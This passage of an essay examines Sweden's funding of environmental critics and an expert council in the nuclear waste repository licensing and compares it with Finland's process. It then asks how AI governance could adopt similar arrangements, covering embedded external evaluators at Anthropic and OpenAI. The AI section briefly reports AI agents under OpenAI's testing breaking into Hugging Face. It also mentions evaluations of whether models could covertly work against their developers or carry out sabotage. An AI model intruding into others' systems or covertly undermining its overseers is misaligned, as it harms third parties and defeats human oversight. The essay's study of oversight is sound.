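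The municipalities did gain a good deal. From 2025 they would be able to charge the Fund for following the stepwise review, commenting on the RD&D programme and taking part in SKB's annual meetings, within an existing ceiling of SEK 10 million. They have a better claim to money for informing the public than a national office in Gothenburg does, because they are elected, will live with the repository and can bring local safety concerns to SSM.

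The municipalities are a weaker substitute for critics of the safety case. The government wanted them to review SKB's work from a local perspective, and Östhammar had told its councillors in 2020 that it relied on SSM's judgement about long-term safety. SKB and Sydkraft accepted that the Fund should pay the municipalities, but questioned whether anyone but SSM should review a safety report, given the expertise required. The government also refused to let municipalities use the money to support local groups such as Oss.

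The government said the old support was meant to ensure an all-round examination of the questions and to give the public insight and confidence. Its reasons for ending the support deal almost entirely with insight. It credited the municipalities with making earlier decisions more rounded, but did not explain who would now look for faults that SKB and SSM had both missed.

The government also treated the lack of a defined role inconsistently. Its bill records the opponents' complaint that the organisations had no designated part in the remaining process. The municipalities had no defined part in the stepwise review either, but the government wrote that the lack of rules was no obstacle to paying them.

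The government did treat both alike on legal costs. The municipalities wanted the Fund to cover the cost of taking part in the permit case, and the government refused, partly because this too might entitle one side to have the industry pay its costs.

### The vote in committee

Two parties tried to restore the support. In *med anledning av prop. 2023/24:41 Finansiering av kommuners medverkan*, a motion for the Left Party, Hanna Gunnarsson asked the government to follow the 2022 memorandum. She argued that abolishing the grant had removed all the money reserved for independent scrutiny of nuclear waste and wasted the expertise MKG had built up. She wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency's grants were a poor replacement because the government had cut them too and many other organisations also wanted them. The Green Party made a similar request in its own motion.

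Gunnarsson saw the decision as part of a wider policy. The government had also cut or abolished support for adult education, ethnic organisations, consumer groups, and information about foreign aid. MKG also thought that the new government had little interest in supporting civil society. Both opposed the decision, and the government gave no such motive in its bill. But a general cut would explain why the money disappeared from the budget nine months before the government published its arguments about nuclear waste.

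Parliament's defence committee dealt with the bill on 2 May 2024. Its report, *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar*, recommended the government's changes and rejected both motions in much the same terms as the bill. Of the 17 members who took part, only two, from the Left and Green parties, dissented on support for the organisations. The Green member, Emma Berginger, said the sums available from the Environmental Protection Agency were marginal compared with the earlier support.

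The Social Democrats had led the government that proposed the new support in 2022. In committee, their five members joined the Centre Party in asking for more money for the municipalities, but they did not vote to restore support for the organisations. By then only two small parties, both already sceptical of the government's approach, backed paying the organisations.

### The Council's mandate runs out

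The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste closed on 31 December 2022, after 30 years. Its terms of reference allowed an extension, but neither the outgoing government nor its successor granted one. The Council's notice announcing the closure gives no reason for it.

The Council's terms already included a closing date, so no one had to justify ending it. Ministers most likely let the Council close because they considered its main task complete once they had decided on the repository. But the Council still had work to do. It had urged SSM to define the stepwise review more precisely, and its reviews of the RD&D programme were part of the safeguard the government had relied on when it granted the licence.

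In its reply to the ministry's proposal, the Council asked for money to be available to municipalities throughout the project, not only during the stepwise review. The Council no longer existed when the government answered. The bill's chapter on public insight describes the RD&D reviews and the local safety boards, which follow safety work at nuclear sites and inform residents. The chapter mentions no body of independent scholars to replace the Council.

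### Scrutiny since 2024

MKG closed its office on 31 December 2023, and its last employee, director Johan Swahn, left the same day. The organisation changed its statutes and continued, with the board taking over the work as volunteers. The board was particularly interested in how to warn people thousands of years from now about the waste. MKG expected to do less and did not know how far it could keep its website up to date. It hosts a copy of the Council's old website.

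Volunteers can still comment when SSM invites views. Milkas, which had lost the same grant, was still writing about SKB's RD&D programme in 2025. But MKG's work on the LOT packages had taken years of requests, meetings with SSM and detailed submissions, and such work is hard to keep up without staff.

In January 2025 SKB asked SSM to approve the PSAR, the safety report it needs before it can start work on the rock for the spent fuel repository. This was the first major test of the repository's stepwise review, which the government had relied on to settle the remaining questions about the canister. By then the Council no longer existed, and the organisations had no earmarked money to examine the report.

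The government left the old provision on siting in the law. It covers only spent fuel, so it would not help organisations at the repository Sweden plans for other long-lived waste. New reactors could make the provision relevant again. Neither the present financing system nor the permit for Forsmark covers their waste. If Sweden had to find a site for a second spent fuel repository, the 2023 bill would still leave organisations a legal route to Fund support, but under the existing rules the payments would again stop 12 months after the announcement of the application.

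## Whether the scrutiny improved the safety case

When the government approved the repository in January 2022, SKB had a better-documented case for the copper canister than the one it filed in 2011. It had run new experiments, published the copper results from LOT and submitted analyses of the five uncertainties the Land and Environment Court had named. It is less clear how much of this SKB did because Sweden paid environmental organisations and kept a council of scholars, or whether any of it will make the repository safer.

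### Documentation, safety and acceptance

Outside scrutiny can lead to a better documented safety case, a safer repository or a decision that more people accept. Each of these results needs its own evidence, though people often assume that they occur together.

Improvements in documentation are the easiest to judge. A safety case improves when it covers a process it had left out, or reports an experiment in enough detail for others to check. SKB's 2019 supplement addressed the gaps the Court had found in its analysis of the canister. The Council thought the answers incomplete but agreed that SKB had clarified important points.

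A repository becomes safer only if SKB builds or runs it differently, or gives up a design that would have failed. There is no sign that the disputes over copper, LOT or boreholes changed the barriers. SKB still plans to use KBS-3, with a copper shell five centimetres thick. Digging up the LOT packages nevertheless reduced the risk of building a bad repository, even though the results mostly agreed with SKB's theory. If the packages had been badly corroded after 20 years, the government could have stopped the project before SKB put any fuel in the rock. But nobody can observe this kind of benefit in a single project, and LOT provided more evidence about uniform corrosion than about pits.

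Acceptance can exist without either of the other two. In 2006 more than 80 per cent of Östhammar's residents approved of hosting the repository, but only 12 per cent of people nationwide were positive. The Fund had been paying the environmental organisations for about a year by then, and those payments can hardly explain the local support. Scrutiny can also make a project less popular if it uncovers real faults. Taking part did not win over the organisations that Sweden paid, which still challenged the licence in the Supreme Administrative Court.

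### The disputes compared

| Dispute | Who raised it first | Who pursued it | What SKB did | Was SSM already asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper in oxygen-free water | Hultquist at KTH, 1986 | The KTH group, later also the Council and MKG | Ran new experiments, including a repetition of KTH's | Yes, it paid for a review and an independent repetition |
| LOT packages | SKB had planned to retrieve them; MKG and its members called for it from 2011 | MKG | Published the copper results before the licence decision | Partly; it had reviewed the quality of SKB's work in 2010 |
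| Deep boreholes | SKB had studied them before MKG existed | MKG, with one hearing by the Council | Updated its comparison on paper | It accepted SKB's choice of KBS-3 |
| The Court's five uncertainties | SKB had long studied sulphide; the KTH group raised pure water and hydrogen in the metal | The KTH researchers, MKG and the Council | Submitted new analyses in 2019 | Yes, but it would have let SKB answer later |

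The paid organisations most clearly influenced when the scientific problems were to be addressed, although they did not discover those problems. SSM already wanted answers to many of the same questions but was willing to wait until the stepwise review. MKG wanted the LOT results before the government decided, and the Court, after hearing the critics, wanted the canister analyses before that decision too.

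Getting evidence early improves a decision even if the same evidence would have appeared in a later report. The municipality of Östhammar could veto the repository only until the government decided. SKB published the LOT copper results in September 2020, a month before the municipal council took up the repository. But Östhammar relied on SSM's judgement about long-term safety, and SSM did not finish reviewing the results until March 2021.

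The Council's most distinctive subject was the cast iron insert. The Council pressed for more research on the insert, and the government cited this view in its 2022 decision. The citation is good evidence that ministers listened, but weaker evidence that SKB changed its plans.

Foreign specialists, including the panel at the Council's 2009 seminar, also examined the copper question. A broader international review came only after the government had granted the licence. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Kingdom of Sweden ARTEMIS Self-assessment Report 2023* (2023) states that no international peer review of Sweden's framework for managing spent fuel and radioactive waste had taken place before April 2023. The review was to assess the national programme as a whole.

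### Who deserves the credit?

Several parties pressed SKB about copper at the same time, so the credit can't be divided simply among them. Without MKG, the KTH researchers could still have taken part in the Court's hearing and SSM would still have had questions, but MKG would have had much less to say without the researchers. Together they probably changed what SKB did, even though each party can look unnecessary when the others remain.

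The mention of critics in SKB's project charter for the LOT retrieval is still relatively strong evidence, because SKB had no obvious reason to exaggerate their importance in an internal document. The Court's reference to strong objections when it set a high standard of proof is also relatively strong evidence. SKB's reports on boreholes are weak evidence, since the law required it to discuss alternatives anyway.

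The effect of the money is even harder to isolate. Volunteers can write to a regulator or speak at a hearing, but the funding paid for two employees who could ask about the same buried packages from 2011 until SKB dug them up in 2019, and then argue about the results for another year and a half. MKG has had no paid staff since the end of 2023. If SSM receives fewer detailed objections during the stepwise review than it did during licensing, that will be some evidence of the funding's effect, though the rules also give outsiders a smaller role in that review.

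### Finland's route to a licence

Finland is further along with the same disposal method, under a different system of review. Posiva, owned by the country's two nuclear power companies, received its operating licence on 22 October 2026, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). Before disposal starts, Posiva must finish its tests and the Finnish Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) must give separate approval.

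Litmanen, Kojo and colleagues (2017), in *Does technical risk dialogue entail socioeconomic valuation?*, studied how Posiva and STUK dealt with copper corrosion between 2003 and 2013. They describe three licensing steps. The first is a decision in principle, in which the government judges whether the facility is in line with the overall good of society. The host municipality can veto the project at this point, and parliament has to ratify the decision, which it did in 2001. The government then decides on a construction licence and later an operating licence, each of which requires a positive safety assessment from STUK. In their account, no court tests the evidence before any of these decisions.

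Posiva and STUK considered the political phase over once parliament ratified the decision in principle. Citizens could comment on the environmental impact assessment, but Litmanen and colleagues found little or no room for the public in later discussions about safety.

Finnish licence holders pay STUK's regulatory costs, much as the Swedish Fund covers part of SSM's. Litmanen and colleagues do not mention similar funding for critics, so it is uncertain whether Finnish organisations had any public money for this work. Greenpeace, the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation and three smaller groups published criticism between 2011 and 2013. But the opponents' strongest arguments had been mostly ethical, and they were weaker on technical questions. In Sweden, MKG had a paid office and had built its reputation on technical questions.

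The nearest Finnish counterpart to the Swedish Council is an expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Safety. STUK (2015) attached a statement from the committee to its assessment of the construction licence application. The committee gave its statement at STUK's request, whereas the Council advised the government directly and could contradict SSM.

### How the Finnish regulator treated copper

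In its 2003 research programme, Posiva already cited contradictory studies of copper in oxygen-free and salty water, and called for more research in conditions like those of the repository. Posiva and SKB were also working with Canadian partners on a model of how sulphide would corrode copper in compacted bentonite. MKG was not founded until 2004, so the industry had identified both subjects, at least in general terms, before Sweden paid any critics.

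STUK and its outside experts then asked for more in each review:

- **2004:** They wanted tests of creep in the copper.
- **2007:** STUK complained that Posiva had paid too little attention to the risk that creep or stress corrosion could make canisters fail early. Its experts also asked about the worst case for bacteria that turn sulphate into sulphide.
- **2010:** STUK's list of issues needing more research included stress corrosion and corrosion in pure, oxygen-free water. STUK also asked Posiva to consider that some canisters might have manufacturing faults.
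- **2013:** STUK rejected Posiva's next programme, partly because it thought Posiva had not taken its earlier criticism seriously. It accepted the programme only after Posiva had added to it.

These demands overlap heavily with the uncertainties that the Swedish Court named five years later. A determined regulator could evidently raise most of them without a court hearing or a funded opposition. This is evidence against the claim that nobody would have asked these questions if Sweden had not paid MKG.

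But a regulator can become too close to the company it reviews. Litmanen and colleagues concluded that years of discussion had given STUK a partly consultative role, helping to move the project forward. It became more critical again as the construction licence application approached. They cite a 2013 Swedish study in which Tuija Hilding-Rydevik, then a member of the Swedish Council, and two co-authors warned that the priorities of a waste company and its regulator can converge over time. The Finnish researchers had only the official written exchanges, so they could not trace what Posiva and STUK settled in meetings.

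STUK concluded in 2015 that Posiva could build the facility safely. It accepted the safety case for the period after closure, but required Posiva to make it clearer, more reliable and easier to trace before applying for an operating licence. When STUK supported that licence on 4 August 2026, it wanted the safety case updated again within ten years. According to STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026), the regulator's staff and outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. MKG's two employees would have needed 125 years to do as much work, so paid critics on that scale can examine a few weak points but cannot repeat a regulator's review.

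### What Finland owed to Sweden

Finland had no paid critics, but it is a poor test of whether Sweden needed them, because the Finnish work was not done separately. Posiva had developed KBS-3 with SKB for decades, and the two companies tested the placing of canister, clay and backfill at SKB's Äspö laboratory.

The dispute also spread to Finland. Litmanen and colleagues date the intense Swedish debate over copper from 2007 and write that it intensified in Finland only later. STUK made its request about pure water in 2010, three years after the KTH group published its palladium experiment and a year after the Council's seminar. A Finnish research programme then helped to pay for the repetition at Studsvik. When Posiva announced in 2015 that investigations had confirmed that copper would not corrode significantly without oxygen, it could draw on several years of Swedish experiments and argument.

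Finland may have benefited from Swedish scrutiny without paying for it. The Finnish licence does not settle whether the copper will last, since STUK had to judge the same kind of extrapolation as SSM. The comparison shows that a government can license a KBS-3 repository without a court hearing beforehand, but not how much STUK would have asked about copper in pure water if nobody in Sweden had made an issue of it.

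### Did paid critics force evidence into the open?

The Swedish process was less thorough than MKG's director claimed a few months before the Court's main hearing, when he told an audience that it ensured "no stone is left unturned" (Swahn 2017, *Presentation Johan Swahn, MKG, at the ENSREG Fourth European Nuclear Safety Conference*). Nobody drilled a test borehole, and SSM finished its LOT review without making SKB do the detailed study of the hottest copper surfaces that MKG had asked for.

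Pressure from critics probably helped make SKB publish the LOT copper results before the licence decision rather than after it. When the organisations asked for something expensive, or for a different repository, they got very little.

The convergence that Litmanen and colleagues describe is another reason to pay outsiders, because a reviewer who expects the company to be wrong will look in different places from one who expects it to solve its problems. SSM had followed SKB's research for decades and expected the company to close the remaining gaps. MKG had no such confidence in SKB, and it had the time to read the reports. Its distrust sometimes led it to read too much into the evidence, as with the corrosion of package A3.

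This argument is a stronger case for paying critics than for accepting their conclusions. The public record on copper became fuller, but most of the new evidence made rapid uniform corrosion look less likely.

### Did they mainly cause delay?

One view is that the critics held up the project for little gain, because Sweden spent years confirming what its specialists already believed. The regulator, SSM, recommended the licence in January 2018, and the evidence SKB added later only strengthened SSM's opinion. OKDIARIO, a Spanish news site, reports that SKB found no reason to think corrosion in pure, oxygen-free water would exceed the established predictions by enough to matter for safety.

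Posiva waited just under three years for its construction licence, from December 2012 to November 2015, while SKB waited almost 11 years for the government's approval. But Finland had settled the political question in 2001 and started building underground 22 years before the operating licence, according to Deutschlandfunk. That early work was an investigation facility that Posiva planned to make part of the repository, so Posiva learned about the rock at Olkiluoto from underground before applying for the construction licence.

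Much of the Swedish delay also came before the Court asked for more information about the canister. SSM took almost seven years to reach its opinion, while STUK delivered its statement on the construction licence about two years after the ministry requested it. The critics may have added to SSM's workload, but nothing suggests that they caused most of the difference.

The period after January 2018 is more relevant. In June 2017 Swahn expected the government's first decision in 2019, but it came in January 2022. That suggests a further delay of two to three years. The Court's questions about copper certainly caused part of it, because SKB needed until the spring of 2019 to answer them and others then needed time to comment. But parliament also had to clarify who would be responsible for the sealed repository, Östhammar had to decide whether to use its veto, and the government separated the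 storage at Clab from the main case.

Finland also had long delays. Posiva applied for its operating licence at the end of 2021 and waited nearly five years. STUK extended the deadline for its statement three times, according to OKDIARIO. World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review* quotes STUK as blaming "deficiencies and inconsistencies" in Posiva's material, and adds that STUK had to review technical changes Posiva had made. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* describes closer supervision of Posiva's organisation. None of this required a funded opposition. Dagens PS's *Klartecken* credits the regulator with forcing additional safety studies.

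There is no good estimate of what the Swedish delay cost, but the scrutiny could have cost more than the grants to the organisations. Those grants totalled at most about SEK 63 million between 2005 and 2023. If the organisations' criticism had raised the project's cost of SEK 150 billion by only 0.1 per cent, the increase would have been SEK 150 million, more than twice the grants.

The same calculation can favour the critics. If outside scrutiny reduced the chance of having to repeat the whole project by one in a thousand, it would also be worth SEK 150 million. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the result depends on how likely one thinks it was that SKB had made a serious mistake about copper before the extra work was done.

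The charge of delay is strongest for uniform corrosion by pure water, since even the KTH group's 2015 estimate left most of the shell intact. It is weaker for sulphide, stress corrosion and embrittlement, because STUK had also wanted Posiva to study them or the Council still considered them open in 2019. Not all these questions were settled in 2018, although SSM was confident that future research would resolve them.

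### Did the money buy legitimacy?

The claim that Sweden paid critics mainly to make its decision legitimate draws much of its support from later events. The Council and the organisations' grant both ended within two years of the licence, before SKB had submitted the safety report it needed to start work on the rock. A government that valued outside criticism chiefly for its effect on the engineering would have had good reason to keep paying for it at that stage, while one that mainly wanted a decision people could accept would have had less reason to continue after granting the licence.

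From the beginning, the support was meant to build public trust as well as improve SKB's studies. Swahn said people saw the organisations' participation as a way to improve "the quality of the discourse". An evaluator of the Council's transparency programme concluded in 2012 that the programme had given the organisations more authority in the debate but had failed to influence the key decisions, which SKB and the government still controlled.

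However, the timing is less damning than it looks. The government that granted the licence also proposed paying the organisations until about 2038, and the next government dropped the proposal. If the money had been part of a settled plan to win acceptance, the ministry would probably not have proposed another 15 years of funding after the decision.

Funding the organisations also did not buy their consent, since they opposed the repository in two courts. Their participation may have made the process look fairer to undecided people, but it also gave opponents better arguments.

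Strauss, cited by Litmanen and colleagues, concluded that Finland's environmental assessment channelled public participation into an orderly procedure with little influence on the decision. Public participation can thus help legitimise a project whether or not the state pays the critics. Participation did not persuade everyone in Finland either. After the government granted the operating licence, Heinz Smital of Greenpeace warned that groundwater could become radioactive if the copper containers failed, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP*.

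## Whether AI governance could adopt similar arrangements

In the autumn of 2026 two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began placing independent evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had pledged to do so in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised the same. Outsiders had already tested some of the companies' models before release. The new arrangements followed a series of incidents. In the best known, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September the two companies, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes external audits.

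Sweden's arrangements had seven parts that AI governance could copy separately: a fee on the industry, a public body to distribute it, rules on who could apply, access to the safety case, a right to be heard, a decision-maker who had to give reasons, and a standing council of experts. By December 2026 some evaluators had good access and governments had set up expert panels, but most of the other parts were missing.

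### Auditors and critics

An auditor checks a company's work against a standard, so even an excellent audit can miss a mistake that the company and the standard share. A paid critic may argue that the standard itself is wrong. SSM's consultants did something close to an audit when they checked how SKB had handled the copper from the LOT packages, while MKG questioned the theory of corrosion behind the experiment.

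Signatories of the White House accord agreed to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026): technical controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company decides what its controls are meant to do, and the auditor checks whether they do it.

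The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The title of Freedman and Hadfield (2026), *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, gives the common argument for outside checks. California legislators have tried to regulate the people who would do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. But neither bill, in its 2025 form, would have paid anyone to dispute the standards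 that certifiers and auditors apply.

The nearest thing to MKG in AI is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as a safety case. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on the risks of AI systems doing AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research.

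This is criticism in the Swedish sense, since METR attacked the reasoning rather than merely checking whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure. But METR works with Anthropic by agreement, whereas MKG never needed SKB's goodwill to read the application. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many people go into evaluation because they see it as fully cooperative, but that it stops being so once a result calls for action the developer dislikes.

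### Who pays, and who qualifies

Nobody collects a fee from AI developers to pay for outside scrutiny, and there seems to be no published proposal for a levy that would fund critics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

Donors or the developers themselves currently pay for outside evaluations of AI. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and credits to use them. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work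 and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Donations keep METR financially independent of the developers, which is much of what the Nuclear Waste Fund did for MKG. But they don't make developers pay for the scrutiny their products make necessary, and donors can lose interest. A grant from the AI Security Institute also has a drawback seen in Sweden, where SSM both reviewed SKB's work and funded SKB's critics. The institute tests AI models too, so a group that depended on it might hesitate to criticise its methods. A separate grants office would be better placed to distribute a levy.

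Rules on who qualifies as an evaluator are further along, but the companies and evaluators have written them. Anthropic asks for expertise in testing advanced models and for independence, which rules out holding shares in the company under evaluation (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). SecureBio, an evaluator that studies biological risks, follows its own principles, which build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI has protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

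Accenture's ties to Anthropic show why such rules matter. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic's fees for this work, but it has an interest in keeping Anthropic as a partner.

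Under Sweden's membership rule, organisations qualified by whom they represented, not by their expertise. A similar rule for AI would favour large consumer groups and trade unions over small research organisations like METR, which has no mass membership. For AI critics, a rule against financial ties to developers would be more useful than a minimum number of members, although it would not settle who would represent the public.

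### What a Swedish-sized levy would raise

The Fund could pay environmental organisations at most SEK 3.5 million a year. It paid out about SEK 964 million in total in 2002, before this support began. In 2024, after the support had ended, it paid out SEK 4,053 million, according to Kärnavfallsfonden's *Disbursements* (2025). If its annual payments between 2005 and 2016 fell between those totals, the cap was between 0.09 and 0.36 per cent of each year's total.

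Those shares could apply to a developer's safety budget or to its revenue. For the budget, the example uses the commitment by Anthropic and Accenture to invest at least $1 billion each in AI safety over five years. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year for each company. This is a minimum for one partnership, so Anthropic's whole safety budget may be much larger. For revenue, the example uses a round $10 billion a year, and the result rises or falls in proportion to that figure.

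| Base | At 0.09 per cent | At 0.36 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety budget of $200 million a year | About $170,000 | About $730,000 |
| Revenue of $10 billion a year | About $8.6 million | About $36 million |

The safety budget is the closer match, because the Fund also paid mostly for making a hazard safe. At ten kronor to the dollar, the Swedish cap was worth about $350,000, within the first row's range. The low end of that range might pay for one specialist in San Francisco, and the high end for an office about the size of MKG's.

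Under a levy on safety spending, a developer that spent little on safety would pay little for critics, although it probably needed them more. Sweden's fee depended mainly on how much electricity a company produced. A levy based on revenue, or on the amount of computing a developer uses for training, would be closer to Sweden's.

A levy on revenue would also raise more than critics need at first. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, a team of six costs $1.8 million, or 0.018 per cent of $10 billion in revenue. A government could start with a levy far below the Swedish share and still pay for three times as many people as MKG employed, so cost is a poor reason to reject the idea.

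### What the evaluators can read

Most of SKB's application was public. AI developers also publish some documents, partly because the law requires it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, and meets requirements under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A critic can learn from such a framework how the company says it manages these risks, but needs more information to judge the quality of the evidence about a particular model.

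An evaluator needs the company's permission for that. METR (2026) explained in its review that Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of its February 2026 report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. Since October, six METR employees have had desks, company computers and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

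OpenAI's four assessors started in November on tighter terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compiled many of the details from the parties' announcements. The six arrangements with published terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Team or length | Main limits |
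|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Not given | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff it talks to |
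| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not given | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

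(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding results. Alignment means whether a model pursues what its developers and users want.)

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers complained that the program offered far less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there is no agreed standard yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

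Apollo did secure the valuable right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affects the conclusions. MKG had no such arrangement when SKB kept its orders to the copper laboratories out of SSM's public file, though MKG could complain about the gap without asking SKB first.

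### Who has to listen

In Sweden, critics could put their case to a court, and the government had to publish reasons for its decision. AI critics have no similar right in decisions to release a model, because the developer normally makes those decisions itself. Under the accord, an external auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds, but nothing in the published summaries requires it to hear other critics or answer them in public.

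The EU comes closest to having an outside decision-maker. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the provider does not need a licence to release it, so a critic who wants to prevent a release has no proceeding to join.

American courts may still hear some of the evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to defend its safety practices to a judge, but usually after the damage is done, and the state chooses the issues. In Sweden, the Land and Environment Court put the burden of proof on SKB before SKB had built anything.

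The new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior US officials, is to coordinate with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Critics can presumably contribute, but the report is a general one, whereas MKG's most effective demands were for specific evidence that SKB had to produce before a specific decision.

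### Councils of experts

Two bodies in AI governance resemble the Swedish Council. One is the scientific panel of independent experts that the AI Act provides for, which advises the EU's AI Office. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons, and the Commission can then use its powers to investigate. The Swedish Council could warn the government about the iron insert, but it had no such formal procedure for starting an investigation.

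The International AI Safety Report is closer to the Council's reports on the state of knowledge. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the large group of researchers who write it. It surveys the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, but it avoids recommending policies. The Council also judged whether SKB had made its case in its research programmes and licence application, whereas the report does not assess any company's case for a particular model.

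The Council's strength was that it reviewed the same developer's plans every three years, shortly before the government had to rule on them. A government could do the same for AI by asking a council to review each large developer's risk report and then replying to the council in writing. The American accord creates nothing similar. Its Super Intelligence Force consists of officials, and Swedish ministers could already get advice from officials without the Council.

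### Months instead of decades

MKG spent eight years asking SKB to dig up the LOT packages. An AI developer can train, release and replace a model in a fraction of that time, so a critic may finish a report on a model that few people still use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

The shortage of time also affects the quality of the work. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued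 OpenAI.)

This is a reason to pay for permanent offices rather than give up on critics. Staff who have followed a company for years already know where its argument is weak when the next report arrives. Developers also reuse methods. If Anthropic used another survey with the same faults to assess a later model, most of METR's objections would still apply. A grant renewed one year at a time, like Sweden's from 2017, would not work.

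### A product that keeps changing

An AI system can change from year to year in ways that copper does not. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or set hundreds of copies to work together, and each change can alter what it does. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it is hard to make test results informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many agents.

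A safety case for AI therefore goes out of date in a way that KBS-3's did not. This makes it more important to ask what conclusions each test can support, which is a critic's job. Sweden's stepwise review partly addresses the problem of outdated safety cases, since SKB must file a new safety report at each stage. An AI regulator could likewise require a new report whenever a developer gives a model much more computing power, new tools or less supervision, and let critics comment on the parts that have changed.

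More consistent testing would also help. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies agree on shared methods for running public benchmarks and report the results for current and older models together. If a critic then found a fault in a shared method, the finding would apply to every company. But a fault that nobody found would also affect every company, much as a weakness in the copper would affect all 6,000 canisters.

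### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A description of how a model helped with a biological weapon, for example, might itself be dangerous. The dispute over copper in KBS-3 raised little of this problem, because publishing a canister's corrosion rate doesn't help anyone steal spent fuel.

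The information critics need is often information that AI companies want to keep secret. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that disputes arose over material that was both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

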